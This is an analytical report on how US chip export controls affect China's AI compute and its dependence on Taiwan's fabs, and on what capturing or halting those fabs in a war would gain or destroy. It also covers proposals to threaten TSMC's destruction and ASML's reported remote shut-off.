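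Russia relied on foreign chips for its missiles and cars, so it had much to lose from a cut-off, but the threat of one did not prevent its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Putin seems to have expected a quick victory, and the mild sanctions that followed his seizure of Crimea in 2014 gave him grounds to expect a weak response. Russia later got many of the chips through traders in China, Hong Kong and Turkey, at higher prices. The failure to deter Russia suggests that threatening a cut-off does little to deter a leader who values the territory highly and expects to win quickly. Beijing may view Taiwan similarly, in which case the threat that Washington gave up by imposing chip controls in October 2022 had little deterrent value.

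The comparison with Russia has limits. Western governments did not clearly threaten in advance to freeze the Russian central bank's reserves, so Putin was weighing a smaller penalty than he got. China depends more than Russia on manufacturing for export and on imported components, and its leaders have been able to study Russia's experience. They may have learnt that the West will accept more economic pain than they had thought, or that a large country can withstand sanctions for years.

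### Which cases people remember

A short list of famous cases is a poor way to estimate how often denial leads to war, because cases that ended in war, such as Pearl Harbor, are better known than those that did not, such as CoCom. Scholarly work can have the same bias. Fordham criticises Copeland for studying only crises, wars and the periods that led up to them, which leaves out relationships that stayed peaceful, such as that between Britain and the United States after 1896. The bias also affects judgments about deterrence, because its failures are much easier to see than its successes.

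Even a larger collection of cases could mislead, because governments tend to embargo countries they already distrust. Suppose there are 100 pairs of rivals, of which 50 are tense, with a 30 per cent chance of war, and 50 are calm, with a 10 per cent chance. Embargoes have no effect on the chance of war, but governments impose them in 40 of the tense pairs and only 10 of the calm ones. War breaks out in 13 of the 50 pairs with an embargo and in 7 of the 50 without one. A researcher who did not know which pairs were tense would conclude that embargoes nearly double the risk.

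In both cases, military action preceded the restrictions. The United States embargoed China when the two were already fighting in Korea, and it froze Japan's assets because Japanese troops had moved close enough to attack Malaya and the Dutch East Indies. Japan's case is still unusually informative because historians can read what its leaders told one another before and after the freeze and see which plans changed. China's leaders have published no comparable record of their discussions since the chip controls began in October 2022.

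## Industry data on chip supply and dependence

Planners could predict when Japan's oil would run out in 1941, but they cannot predict such a date for China's AI chips. Industry data can still show whether China is falling further behind in compute, how much it relies on chips made in Taiwan, and how fast American companies are becoming able to do without Taiwan.

Most of the figures are outsiders' estimates. Researchers usually convert different chips into "H100-equivalents" by dividing a chip's total processing performance by that of Nvidia's H100. This overstates how well Huawei's chips perform in practice, because their software is much less mature than Nvidia's. Outsiders also miss some of China's computing capacity. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the data on Chinese AI computing clusters as a lower bound because coverage is limited and China discloses little.

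### China's share of the world's AI compute

Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips made in China, according to *Geopolitics of AI* by the research group Epoch AI. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of AI chips at the end of 2025, a share that had fallen over time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

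The ownership count leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI puts these at about 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, though the number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The world had just over 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. China's 5 per cent share of that is about 750,000, and adding the smuggled chips raises its share to about 9 per cent. Smuggling could therefore explain most of the difference between the two estimates.

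Higher figures for China's share of global compute usually rely on a different measure. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives China about 11 per cent, rising to around 15 per cent by 2031, but it measures compute by the electricity the chips draw. Chinese chips do 10 to 30 per cent as much computing per watt as imported ones, according to a Goldman Sachs report cited in World Journal's *中國資料中心容量世界第二 僅次美國*, so measuring in watts inflates China's share. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering claims 21 per cent for China and 46 per cent for the United States, and expects China to reach 30 per cent by 2030. His figures, reported in Global Times' *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, cover all kinds of computing.

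It is less clear whether China's share is still falling. The world's AI computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The market research firm IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur expect China's to grow by 88 per cent in 2026, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. At those rates, a share of 10 per cent would fall to about 7 per cent in a year. But an engineer at a Chinese government research institute cited growth of 177 per cent in the year to June 2026, which would mean China's share was rising slightly. The 88 per cent figure fits better with Goldman's finding that Chinese companies were filling new data centres slowly, partly because they could not get enough chips.

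China has enough buildings and electricity that it could add compute quickly if it could get the chips, which are the input the controls target. The research firm SemiAnalysis, also cited by World Journal, counts more than 24 gigawatts of data centres in China, against about 56 in the United States at the end of 2026 and 14 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa together.

The controls explain much of China's small share. Before they began, Nvidia got 20 to 25 per cent of its revenue from China, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025). Nvidia will ship an estimated 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100s. If China could buy a fifth of them, it would add 4.6 million H100-equivalents in one year. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China has the same amount in total, including rented and smuggled chips, according to ServerNews' *Китай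 обходит санкции США через облака*. An April 2026 estimate in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* is lower, at 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

Chinese companies could probably have paid for those chips. At roughly $40,000 each, the chips would have cost about $47 billion, and China's four largest internet companies plan to invest about $100 billion in 2026. Without the controls, China might hold about a fifth of the world's AI compute instead of a tenth. The United States would still be well ahead. Goldman expects the five biggest US technology companies to invest about $764 billion in 2026 (Heffernan 2026, *United States vs China*). The Chinese companies might spend more, though, if they had better chips to buy.

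### What Huawei and SMIC can make

In December 2025 CFR argued that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, was falling further behind Nvidia. Nvidia's best chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and the two companies' published plans implied that they would be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Huawei hoped to compensate by making more chips, but CFR calculated that even if it made a hundred times as many by 2027, their total computing power would be less than half that of Nvidia's output.

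Huawei has since made more chips than CFR thought likely, though CFR was about right on compute. CFR's main estimate for 2025 was 400,000 chips, and its deliberately aggressive assumption was 800,000. Epoch AI now puts the number for that year at 800,000, and shipment figures in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* give 812,000. For 2026 Epoch AI expects 1.5 million, halfway between CFR's two assumptions. Those chips equal about 880,000 H100s, or less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output, and the share reaches only 6 per cent at the upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range.

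Much of Huawei's recent output contained foreign parts. TSMC made nearly three million processor dies (the bare pieces of silicon inside a chip) that went to Huawei in 2023 and 2024 in breach of US rules, and Huawei's main 2025 AI chip needs two of them. Chinese companies also stockpiled more than ten million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 controls. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. It is the chip industry's closest equivalent to Japan's oil stockpile, but China has a better chance of replacing what it uses than Japan did. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to go from starting 5,000 wafers of this memory a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028. In the meantime, Huawei is fitting about half its chips with slower memory.

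Using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. That is a fall from nearly 4 per cent in 2026 if the comparison includes stockpiled and smuggled parts and the slower memory, but if it includes only chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Nvidia's lead halves from about 200 times to about 100. A Chinese official responsible for self-sufficiency would therefore see progress while an AI company saw its shortage get worse. Epoch AI also gives an optimistic case for 2030 in which Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

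The gap in chip quality is steadier when measured in years than as a ratio. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) find in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the speed of Nvidia's best chips on 16-bit numbers has doubled every 1.43 years. At that pace, a rival four years behind has chips about one-seventh as fast (2 to the power of 4/1.43 is about seven), which is close to the gap Epoch AI measures today. Epoch AI expects the ratio to reach 17.5 in 2027 as Nvidia releases new generations, but thinks Huawei will remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

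Huawei may be moving a little faster than these forecasts assume. CFR expected it to have no chip better than Nvidia's H200 until the Ascend 960, due at the end of 2027. According to ServerNews, Huawei has since said that a version of that chip for training models will be ready in the first quarter of 2027. Huawei is also good at linking large numbers of chips, and plans systems of 8,192. But when the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, Huawei's engineers could not get a training run to finish, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips.

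American policy has narrowed the gap in the chips China may buy much more than Huawei has narrowed the gap in the chips China can make. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that, under the earlier rules, the best controlled chips were 23.6 times as powerful as the best chips Chinese buyers could get without special permission. The rule change that opened the way for the H200 reduced this ratio to 3.54. The lower ratio reflects what China may buy, but few of the permitted chips have arrived.

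### The machines China cannot buy

Huawei's lag comes mostly from manufacturing. SMIC, which makes its chips, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre with its best mass-production process, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it prints fine patterns by exposing each layer several times on older machines, which takes longer and ruins more chips. In July 2025 the processor in Huawei's newest folding laptop still came from the 7-nanometre process that SMIC had used for a Huawei phone in 2023, according to GuruFocus' *Huawei's 7nm Chip Stalls Expose China's AI Weakness*. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to fit about 20 per cent more transistors into the same area, and TSMC's chips to remain about twice as dense through 2030.

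A Chinese EUV machine would remove this limit. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not made working chips. ASML took nearly two decades to go from its first prototype to commercial production, though China can learn from ASML's example and has hired some of its former engineers. Epoch AI thinks China's own machines are unlikely to be ready until after 2030, which agrees with the assessments that Pham and Scholten found credible. Huawei also plans to stack layers of circuits to get around SMIC's limits, but the first AI chip built this way is not due until 2030.

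These dates are all uncertain, but they matter for the theory of preventive war. If Chinese leaders expect their industry to overcome its limits in the 2030s, they expect to be behind in AI hardware for about a decade. That gives them a weaker motive for war than permanent inferiority would, and a reason to wait.

The equipment controls are the main reason for SMIC's position, but part of the cause predates October 2022. The Netherlands was already withholding EUV machines during the first Trump administration. Huawei's growth has more varied causes, including the subsidies China had been giving its chip industry for years. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes state support at every level from chips to applications. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* argues that selling capable American chips in China would weaken the incentive to improve Chinese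 ones.

The timing partly supports Brookings's argument. In 2024, two years into the controls, Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China while Huawei supplied 200,000, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Huawei's output quadrupled the next year, when Washington and then Beijing restricted sales of Nvidia's H20. Huawei would have grown without either decision, but probably with fewer customers. Its large stock of TSMC dies also helped it increase output.

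### How far Chinese models trail

Chinese AI models are much closer to American ones than the figures for compute suggest. TIME, citing Epoch AI, reports that they have lagged by seven months on average, and the Institute for Progress puts the lag at about six and a half. On Arena, a site where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, the best American model scored 1,503 in March 2026 and the best Chinese one 1,464. If Arena's scores work like chess ratings, a 39-point lead means users prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. Stanford's AI Index describes the gap as 2.7 per cent, but percentages mean little on a scale without a natural zero.

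The Institute for Progress has tried to explain why the lag is so short. It says the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training models, which alone would imply a lead of about 13 months, according to Heffernan. Chinese companies recover about half of that through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. China denies American accusations that its developers do this maliciously. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount to the lead, it adds a little over three months. Another doubling, to 32 times, would then increase the lead without distillation only from 13 months to about 16. Stopping distillation would lengthen the actual lead far more.

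By the same arithmetic, if the controls have halved China's compute, they account for about three months of the lag. This estimate is rough, but only a very large error would put the true figure in years.

Average lags can hide weaknesses that matter to a government. A joint American and British assessment found that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model released in July 2026, was well behind the newest American models in cyber capabilities. Compute also limits how many customers a company can serve. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI, though their low prices must explain some of the gap.

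In the argument for preventive war, the most important deadline is the point at which the United States gains a lead that China can never make up. According to current data, the United States has a large and probably growing advantage in hardware, but its lead in models has stayed at about half a year. That lead could still frighten someone who expects AI progress to accelerate suddenly, and the industry figures are not enough to determine whether it will.

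### AI chips that China still gets from Taiwan

Chinese companies now legally buy few AI chips from Taiwan, but most of their compute still comes from chips made there. The Institute for Progress expects American-designed chips to supply about 65 per cent of the compute available to China in 2027, and TSMC makes nearly all of those chips. TSMC also made many of the dies in Huawei's older chips.

Licences are a poor guide to how many chips are legally sold. The Commerce Department has approved the sale of about 880,000 of the less advanced American chips to Chinese buyers, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee records reported in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. Since each is at least as powerful as an H100, these chips would roughly equal Huawei's entire output for 2026. But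 Nvidia officially shipped no AI chips to Chinese customers in the first half of the year. Deliveries since have been small, with most of the H200s held up in Hong Kong.

China provided 20 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, but very little in early 2026. In May, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described the company's share of the Chinese market as zero. Later revenue figures may be harder to interpret, because Nvidia could count chips held in Hong Kong as sales even if none had reached Chinese data centres.

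Chinese designs have taken most of the market that Nvidia lost in China. The investment bank Bernstein estimated that Nvidia's share fell from 66 per cent in 2024 to 40 per cent in 2025, and forecast 8 per cent for 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that the research firm TrendForce expects Chinese chips to make up nearly 90 per cent of sales in 2026. In December 2025, TrendForce had forecast only about half. A Chinese count puts Nvidia's 2025 share at 55 per cent, or 2.2 million chips. That would be almost half of all the AI chips Nvidia is thought to have sold worldwide that year, so the count probably includes weaker graphics cards. Even a 90 per cent share for Chinese chips would not show that supply is large enough, because they could reach that share while China buys far less compute than it wants.

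Chinese companies get most of the rest by renting and smuggling. Chips rented abroad, roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, provide about a fifth of China's compute and a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Before Washington restricted the practice in November 2026, the Institute for Progress expected rented compute to reach 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. China will lose much of this compute if regulators enforce the new rule.

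For AI chips, the data support McKinney and Harris. The controls, and to a lesser extent Beijing's own actions, have removed most of the legal supply that China would lose in a war, and the November rule may remove much of what its companies rent.

### Phone chips and older types

China's dependence on Taiwan for other chips has changed much less. SMIC makes the processors in Huawei's phones, because the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. Other Chinese phone makers, such as Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo, buy most of their processors from Qualcomm and Taiwan's MediaTek, which both rely on TSMC. Some also design their own processors for TSMC to make, and the foundry rules of November 2026 might stop TSMC from making those.

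Beijing might end some of this dependence itself. CFR's *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* reports that Chinese regulators were considering in September 2026 whether to bar companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having advanced chips made abroad, including at TSMC. CFR points out that a government that wanted Taiwan mainly for its fabs would be unlikely to plan an industry that does without them. The ban would also leave China with less to lose if Taiwan's fabs stopped production.

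Older chips go into cars, appliances and industrial machinery. Two smaller Taiwanese companies, UMC and PSMC, are major suppliers of them, according to Insurance Journal (2026). China's own fabs are expanding fastest in these chips, since they can still buy most of the machines they need. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies aiming for over 70 per cent self-sufficiency across the whole chip industry by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Beijing earlier set a similar target for 2025, so the new date deserves some scepticism.

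Across all types of chips, China is still more vulnerable than the United States to a supply disruption. Epoch AI traced where chips end up using tables of what each industry buys from every other, and estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States. The AI chips that export controls keep out of China make little difference to this exposure. Any fall in China's need for Taiwan's older chips comes more from China's own investment than from American rules, although the threat of new rules gives Chinese manufacturers another reason to buy domestic chips.

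### How far the United States depends on Taiwan

According to Insurance Journal, Taiwan makes 62 per cent of the world's most advanced logic chips (which process data rather than store it), and TSMC earns 70 per cent of all contract chipmakers' revenue. TSMC's share of AI chips is higher still. New competitors to Nvidia do not reduce dependence on Taiwan, because they use the same suppliers. OpenAI turned to TSMC for its first in-house chip, and AMD's newest AI system relies on many Taiwanese companies, CFR notes. Nvidia's Rubin platform has 150 supply partners in Taiwan.

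TSMC's first plant in Arizona began volume production at the end of 2024. In January 2026 the company expected the second to follow in the second half of 2027, and a third was under construction. Jacobs reports in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* that TSMC has committed more than $50 billion to these three plants, has agreed to add four more by 2028 and is buying land for at least five others. TSMC promised the dates for later plants under threat of tariffs, and shortages of labour and water could delay them.

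American politicians have set targets well beyond these plans. Trump has said he expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by 2029, and his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wants to move about 40 per cent of Taiwan's chip production to America. Jacobs writes that the projects under way would raise American capacity by about half by 2030 but leave the country with only about 10 per cent of world output. That is about the same as its share in 2022, because other countries are building fabs too.

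The US share of leading-edge chips should rise more. In 2024 the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association forecast that it would rise from almost zero in 2022 to 28 per cent in 2032 for the most advanced logic chips, while Taiwan's share would fall from 69 to 47 per cent. Taiwan would still be the largest producer in 2032, though TSMC's later commitments might speed up the shift.

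Packaging may be the step that takes longest to move out of Taiwan. TSMC has had to send chips made in Arizona to Taiwan for packaging. In January 2026 it was still applying for permits for its first packaging plant in Arizona, while the American company Amkor planned to open one nearby in 2028. Until such plants can handle large volumes, an interruption in Taiwan would also prevent chips made in Arizona from being finished.

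The data therefore support Powers-Riggs and Bresnick's view that the United States will not become independent of Taiwan before 2030, and suggest that independence may take several years longer. American reliance gives China an opportunity to hurt American AI, but the opportunity is shrinking too slowly to force China to decide in any particular year. CFR doubts that the Arizona plants will make a meaningful difference before the AI competition reaches a decisive stage.

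*High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* warns that if China learns to do without Taiwan well before the United States does, any disruption in Taiwan will hurt the United States more than China. This has begun to happen in AI chips, since most of Huawei's future supply will come from the mainland. But the volumes are small. At a million H100-equivalents a year, Huawei would need more than two decades to match Nvidia's 2026 output alone. Before 2030, stopping Taiwan's fabs would keep the American hardware lead from growing but would do little to erase it.

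The chip controls have had almost no effect on any of this. American companies are building at home because of subsidies, tariffs and fear of a war, and the AI boom has increased their need for Taiwan's fabs since 2022.

### Changes since 2022

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls, so the last column below is a judgement based on the evidence above.

| Quantity | 2022 | Latest | Direction | How sure | Part played by the controls |
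|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's share of AI compute | Perhaps a fifth of new chips, judging by Nvidia's revenue | About 10% of compute supplied since 2022 | Down, probably still falling | Right to within a factor of two | Most of the fall, though the US would have led anyway |
| Huawei's output of compute compared with Nvidia's | No reliable figure | Under 4% in 2026 | Towards 1% by 2028 without foreign memory | Good on scale, weak on trend | They limit supply but bring Huawei customers |
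| SMIC's best process | 7 nm, just beginning | 5–7 nm class | Improving slowly | Good | Most of the delay, some of it from curbs older than 2022 |
| Chinese EUV machine | None | Prototype, no working chips | Usable after 2030 | Poor | They made an existing effort more urgent |
| Lag of Chinese AI models | No comparable figure | 6.5 to 7 months | Roughly steady | Fair | Perhaps three months |
| China's share of Nvidia's revenue | 20–25% | Very little in early 2026 | Down | Good | Most of it, with Beijing's refusals since 2025 |
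| American AI chips licensed for China | No licence needed before the controls | About 880,000 approved, few delivered | Approvals up, deliveries stalled | Good for approvals, fair for deliveries | Beijing causes most of the hold-up |
| China's need for Taiwan's other chips | Very high | Still high | Down slowly | Poor | Small, as Chinese investment explains more |
| Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips | 69% | 62% | Down slowly | Fair, as the two counts may differ | Almost none |
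| US share of world chip output | About 10% | About 10% expected in 2030 | Flat overall, rising for advanced chips | Fair | Almost none |
| AI chip packaging outside Taiwan | Very little | Still little | Up from about 2028 | Fair | None |

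## What an attack would gain and destroy

In a war, China could try to capture Taiwan's fabs and make advanced chips for itself, or it could halt their production so that American companies got no new AI chips. Capturing them would require an invasion or a surrender, and the fabs would have to work afterwards. Halting production would require much less, and damage to the fabs would help.

### What a fab needs to keep running

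A leading-edge wafer spends about three months in a fab and goes through more than a thousand steps. No public study has measured how long TSMC could keep running without each of its supplies. The times below are rough judgements for a case in which the fighting has left the buildings and machines intact.

| Input | Main source | How long a leading-edge fab might run without it | What China could use instead |
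|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Taiwanese power stations, mostly burning imported fuel | Minutes to hours | Fuel from the mainland |
| Engineers and technicians | TSMC and its suppliers | Days | Mainland engineers, few of whom have used EUV machines |
| Photoresists and other pure chemicals | Mostly Japan | Weeks to a few months | Chinese products, mainly suited to older processes |
| ASML service and parts | The Netherlands, Germany and the United States | Weeks to months before output fell badly | Parts from other captured machines |
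| Parts for other machines | The United States and Japan | Months | Chinese parts for some machines |
| Design software | Mostly the United States | Indefinitely for existing designs | Pirated or Chinese software |

A fab stops when it runs out of any essential input, and the most urgent is electricity. In June 2019, a 13-minute power cut at a Japanese memory-chip plant disrupted production for about a month. Taiwan stores less than two weeks' supply of the natural gas that generates much of its electricity, but an occupier could import more once the fighting stopped.

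Staff would be harder to replace. EUV machines need what Evertiq's *ASML* calls a small army of technicians, who might well leave during an invasion. Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, write that ASML's machines might not work properly for even a day without someone managing them. Soldiers could force engineers to come to work, but couldn't tell whether they were doing the job well. Collins and Erickson (2023), in *Silicon Hegemon*, write that workers who stayed might refuse to serve a Chinese owner, or quietly sabotage the equipment.

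Chemicals and parts would run out more slowly. Photoresists deteriorate in storage, so nobody can hoard several years' supply, and a poor substitute can be worse than none. In 2019 a bad batch of photoresist cost TSMC about $550 million in revenue. An EUV machine makes light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. The tin gradually dirties the mirror that collects the light, and technicians have to keep cleaning or replacing such parts. China could keep some machines going by stripping others for parts.

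Design software matters least at first, because the fab already holds the masks (the stencils for printing a chip) for the products it makes. China could in principle keep using them to print Nvidia's processors, but it would still need high-bandwidth memory, most of which comes from South Korea.

### Whether ASML could switch off its machines

Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. ASML had reassured the Dutch government that it could do this remotely, and the Netherlands had run simulations of an invasion, according to the South China Morning Post's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*. The sources were anonymous, and both companies and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. TechCentral's version of the story connects the shut-off to ASML's regular servicing and updates of the machines.

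The shut-off command would have to reach the machines. *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (McKinney, 2024) points out that Taiwan depends on 15 fibre-optic cables for its internet connection and that China could cut them before invading. McKinney considers Taiwan's satellite back-up inadequate. A machine that locked itself after losing contact with ASML would avoid this problem, but neither ASML nor TSMC has said whether the machines do this. It is also not publicly known whether Chinese engineers could reverse a shut-off. The reports concern only EUV machines, so a shut-off might not affect TSMC's older production lines.

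### The argument that the fabs are a hollow prize

Christopher McCallion of Defense Priorities calls Taiwan's fabs a "hollow prize". He expects fighting to damage them and many engineers to be unavailable afterwards. In a 2021 report he cites, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, warned that an uncontrolled shutdown would damage equipment that could take months or years to repair or replace. Even if China took the fabs intact, he argues, the United States and its allies could cut off their supplies, and without new machines the fabs would soon fall behind foreign competitors. He also infers from China's efforts to become self-sufficient and to poach Taiwanese engineers that Beijing does not expect to gain their skills by conquest soon.

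Taiwanese officials and executives have argued much the same. Tom's Hardware reported that in October 2022 Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, told lawmakers that the "golden hen" would lay no golden eggs even if China seized it. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said an invasion would leave the company's factories "not operable". Both men had an interest in discouraging an invader, but the list of things a fab needs supports their claim.

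McKinney is less sure, because he thinks Chinese engineers would eventually find a good enough solution, as they did with the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines. SMIC used those to make 7-nanometre chips, which surprised many outsiders. More than 300 DUV machines are probably running in Chinese fabs, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, could show how well Chinese companies can keep chipmaking machines running without foreign support. It would press the Netherlands and Japan to match US restrictions within 150 days, and would end ASML's servicing, software updates and spare parts for machines already in China. The pseudonymous chipmaking writer @lithos_graphein estimates in *Lithography War* (2026) that this would affect 350 advanced machines, and complains that officials and journalists have ignored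 what would happen to them. If most were still running well two years later, the hollow-prize argument would be weaker. Critics of the bill expect Chinese companies to take the machines apart, modify them and copy them.

Chinese toolmakers could not yet replace those machines. They planned to build five DUV machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to a report by The Information cited by the Russian technology site CNews (2026). Those 25 machines would equal about 7 per cent of the number already installed. EUV machines are much harder to build. The US Commerce Department told ASML in June 2026 that it suspected one had reached China. But Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) argue in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* that owning an EUV machine does not give a country the skill to run and maintain it. An invasion could give China many more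 machines to study, and perhaps some of the people who know how to use them.

Captured fabs also look more valuable when compared with China's domestic production than with TSMC's future products. Huawei's AI chip output for 2026 equals less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, so captured fabs running at a twentieth of their present rate could more than double China's supply of AI processors. But Huawei is already short of high-bandwidth memory, and extra processors would be of limited use without it.

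China's best chance of getting working fabs may be to take them without a war. Collins and Erickson imagine Chinese military exercises that scare off shipping for months, until TSMC's market value has fallen from $700 billion to $300 billion. Chinese state investors then offer to buy 51 per cent of the company, and Beijing promises to protect Taiwan's trade if Taipei accepts. The staff and machines would still be in place, and foreign governments might let suppliers keep serving TSMC because their own economies needed the chips. Collins and Erickson consider this unlikely and suggest giving Taiwan's government a veto over any sale. But the scenario shows a weakness in the hollow-prize argument, which depends on Western governments keeping their own companies short of chips for as long as China holds the fabs. Yadav and Reason doubt that those governments could sustain the sanctions.

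### How equipment controls change the value of capture

Controls on chipmaking equipment make Taiwan's fabs more desirable to China because they keep China from building equivalents. McKinney worries that if Chinese efforts to catch up fail, seizing Taiwan's industry may look like the only way to get ahead. But the same foreign control over machines and parts would stop China from running the fabs.

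The controls could eventually make capture more practical, because Chinese companies that lose foreign service have to learn to repair machines and make parts themselves. But by the time they could keep EUV machines running without help, they might be close to building their own and would need TSMC's machines less. Capture would be most tempting during any period when China could maintain EUV machines but not yet produce many. Analysts do not expect a usable Chinese EUV machine before 2030, so that period has probably not begun.

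A ban on servicing ASML's machines in China would reduce the country's chip output at first, but it would also give Chinese engineers practice in maintaining the machines without ASML's support, as an occupier of Taiwan would need to do. A ban on selling new machines would give them less of this practice, since ASML would still support the machines already in China.

### Stopping the fabs to deny chips to the United States

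If China only wanted to keep AI chips from the United States, these difficulties would not matter. A blockade would hold finished chips on the island and keep out fuel and chemicals. A missile strike on power stations would stop the fabs at once, and cyberattacks might stop them temporarily.

Other suppliers could not quickly replace the lost production. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) explains that companies cannot stockpile or substitute chips as they can oil, because a different chip may require new software and new certification. A 2021 study by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which McCallion cites, estimated that permanently replacing Taiwan's foundries would take at least three years and $350 billion.

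The chip controls make this loss unequal. Before October 2022, stopping the fabs would have cut off a large part of Chinese AI companies' chip supply. Today, American companies would lose nearly all of their new AI chips, while Chinese companies would lose mainly the chips they smuggle or rent, along with the few that both governments let through. Huawei's mainland supply would continue. For AI alone, the controls have greatly reduced what China would lose from a blockade.

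But most of China's electronics industry does not make AI systems. Chinese phone makers other than Huawei would lose most of their processors, according to a February 2026 study by Bloomberg Economics. Taiwan also supplies about 18 per cent of carmakers' chips worldwide, though battery-electric cars, in which China specialises, mostly use older types that are easier to get from other countries. China's largest container line, Cosco, could lose about two-thirds of its revenue in a war.

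Chinese factories might still suffer a smaller shortage than foreign ones. In Bloomberg's war scenario, China keeps all the chips it makes for domestic use. Its manufacturers then face a 30 per cent shortage, while output outside China falls by 75 per cent in advanced electronics and 65 per cent in other industries that use chips. China's shortage is smaller mainly because it has invested in older types of chip.

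### The proposal that Taiwan threaten its own fabs

In *Broken Nest* (2021), Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invaded. They wanted to make Taiwan "unwantable", so that conquering it would wreck China's other plans for economic growth and stability. The title comes from a Chinese proverb that no egg can stay whole beneath a broken nest.

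A government that had already lost a war might see little point in ruining its country's main industry, so a threat to do so may not be believable on its own. McKinney and Harris suggest making the destruction automatic once an invasion is confirmed. The United States would plan to evacuate and shelter TSMC's engineers. Taiwan could also announce plans to fire missiles at mainland fabs, including SMIC's in Shanghai. They cite the precedent of Sweden, which threatened to destroy its own iron-ore mines to deter Nazi Germany. They would also have Washington assure Beijing that it does not support Taiwan's independence, to make peace more tolerable for Beijing.

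In *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, David Sacks argues that China would want Taiwan just as much if the island were poor and agrarian, so neither the prospect of gaining TSMC nor that of losing it would decide whether China attacks. He adds that talk of destroying the company helps Chinese propagandists portray the United States as willing to sacrifice Taiwan, and that the threat is unnecessary because American companies could make the fabs useless by withdrawing their support.

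Others object to destroying the fabs. Michèle Flournoy, a former US under secretary of defense, warned that it would do $2 trillion of damage to the world economy in the first year. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* notes that Taiwan needs advanced chips for its own missiles. Yadav and Reason doubt that Beijing would believe a threat to demolish the fabs, and think subtle sabotage of key machines would be more credible.

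Elbridge Colby, whom Trump nominated as the Pentagon's policy chief, favoured destroying TSMC's fabs if China invaded and did not want to leave the decision to Taiwan's government or armed forces, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump nominee favors destroying TSMC fabs if China invades Taiwan*. This position may make the threat to destroy the fabs more believable, but it gives Taiwanese voters good reason to resent it. In 2023 Taiwan's defence minister said he would not let the United States blow up TSMC.

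McKinney answered the critics in 2024. He agrees that China's claim to Taiwan is older than the island's chip industry, but argues that Beijing has held back for 75 years because of the harm an attack would do to China, which now includes losing the fabs. He replies to Flournoy that an invasion would ruin the world economy in any case. He welcomes ASML's remote shut-off as a cleaner version of his own proposal because it avoids explosives and accidental triggering, and he thinks the involvement of a Dutch company and government makes it more credible. He also repeats the objection from *Deterrence Gap* that export controls weaken this threat by carrying out part of it in peacetime.

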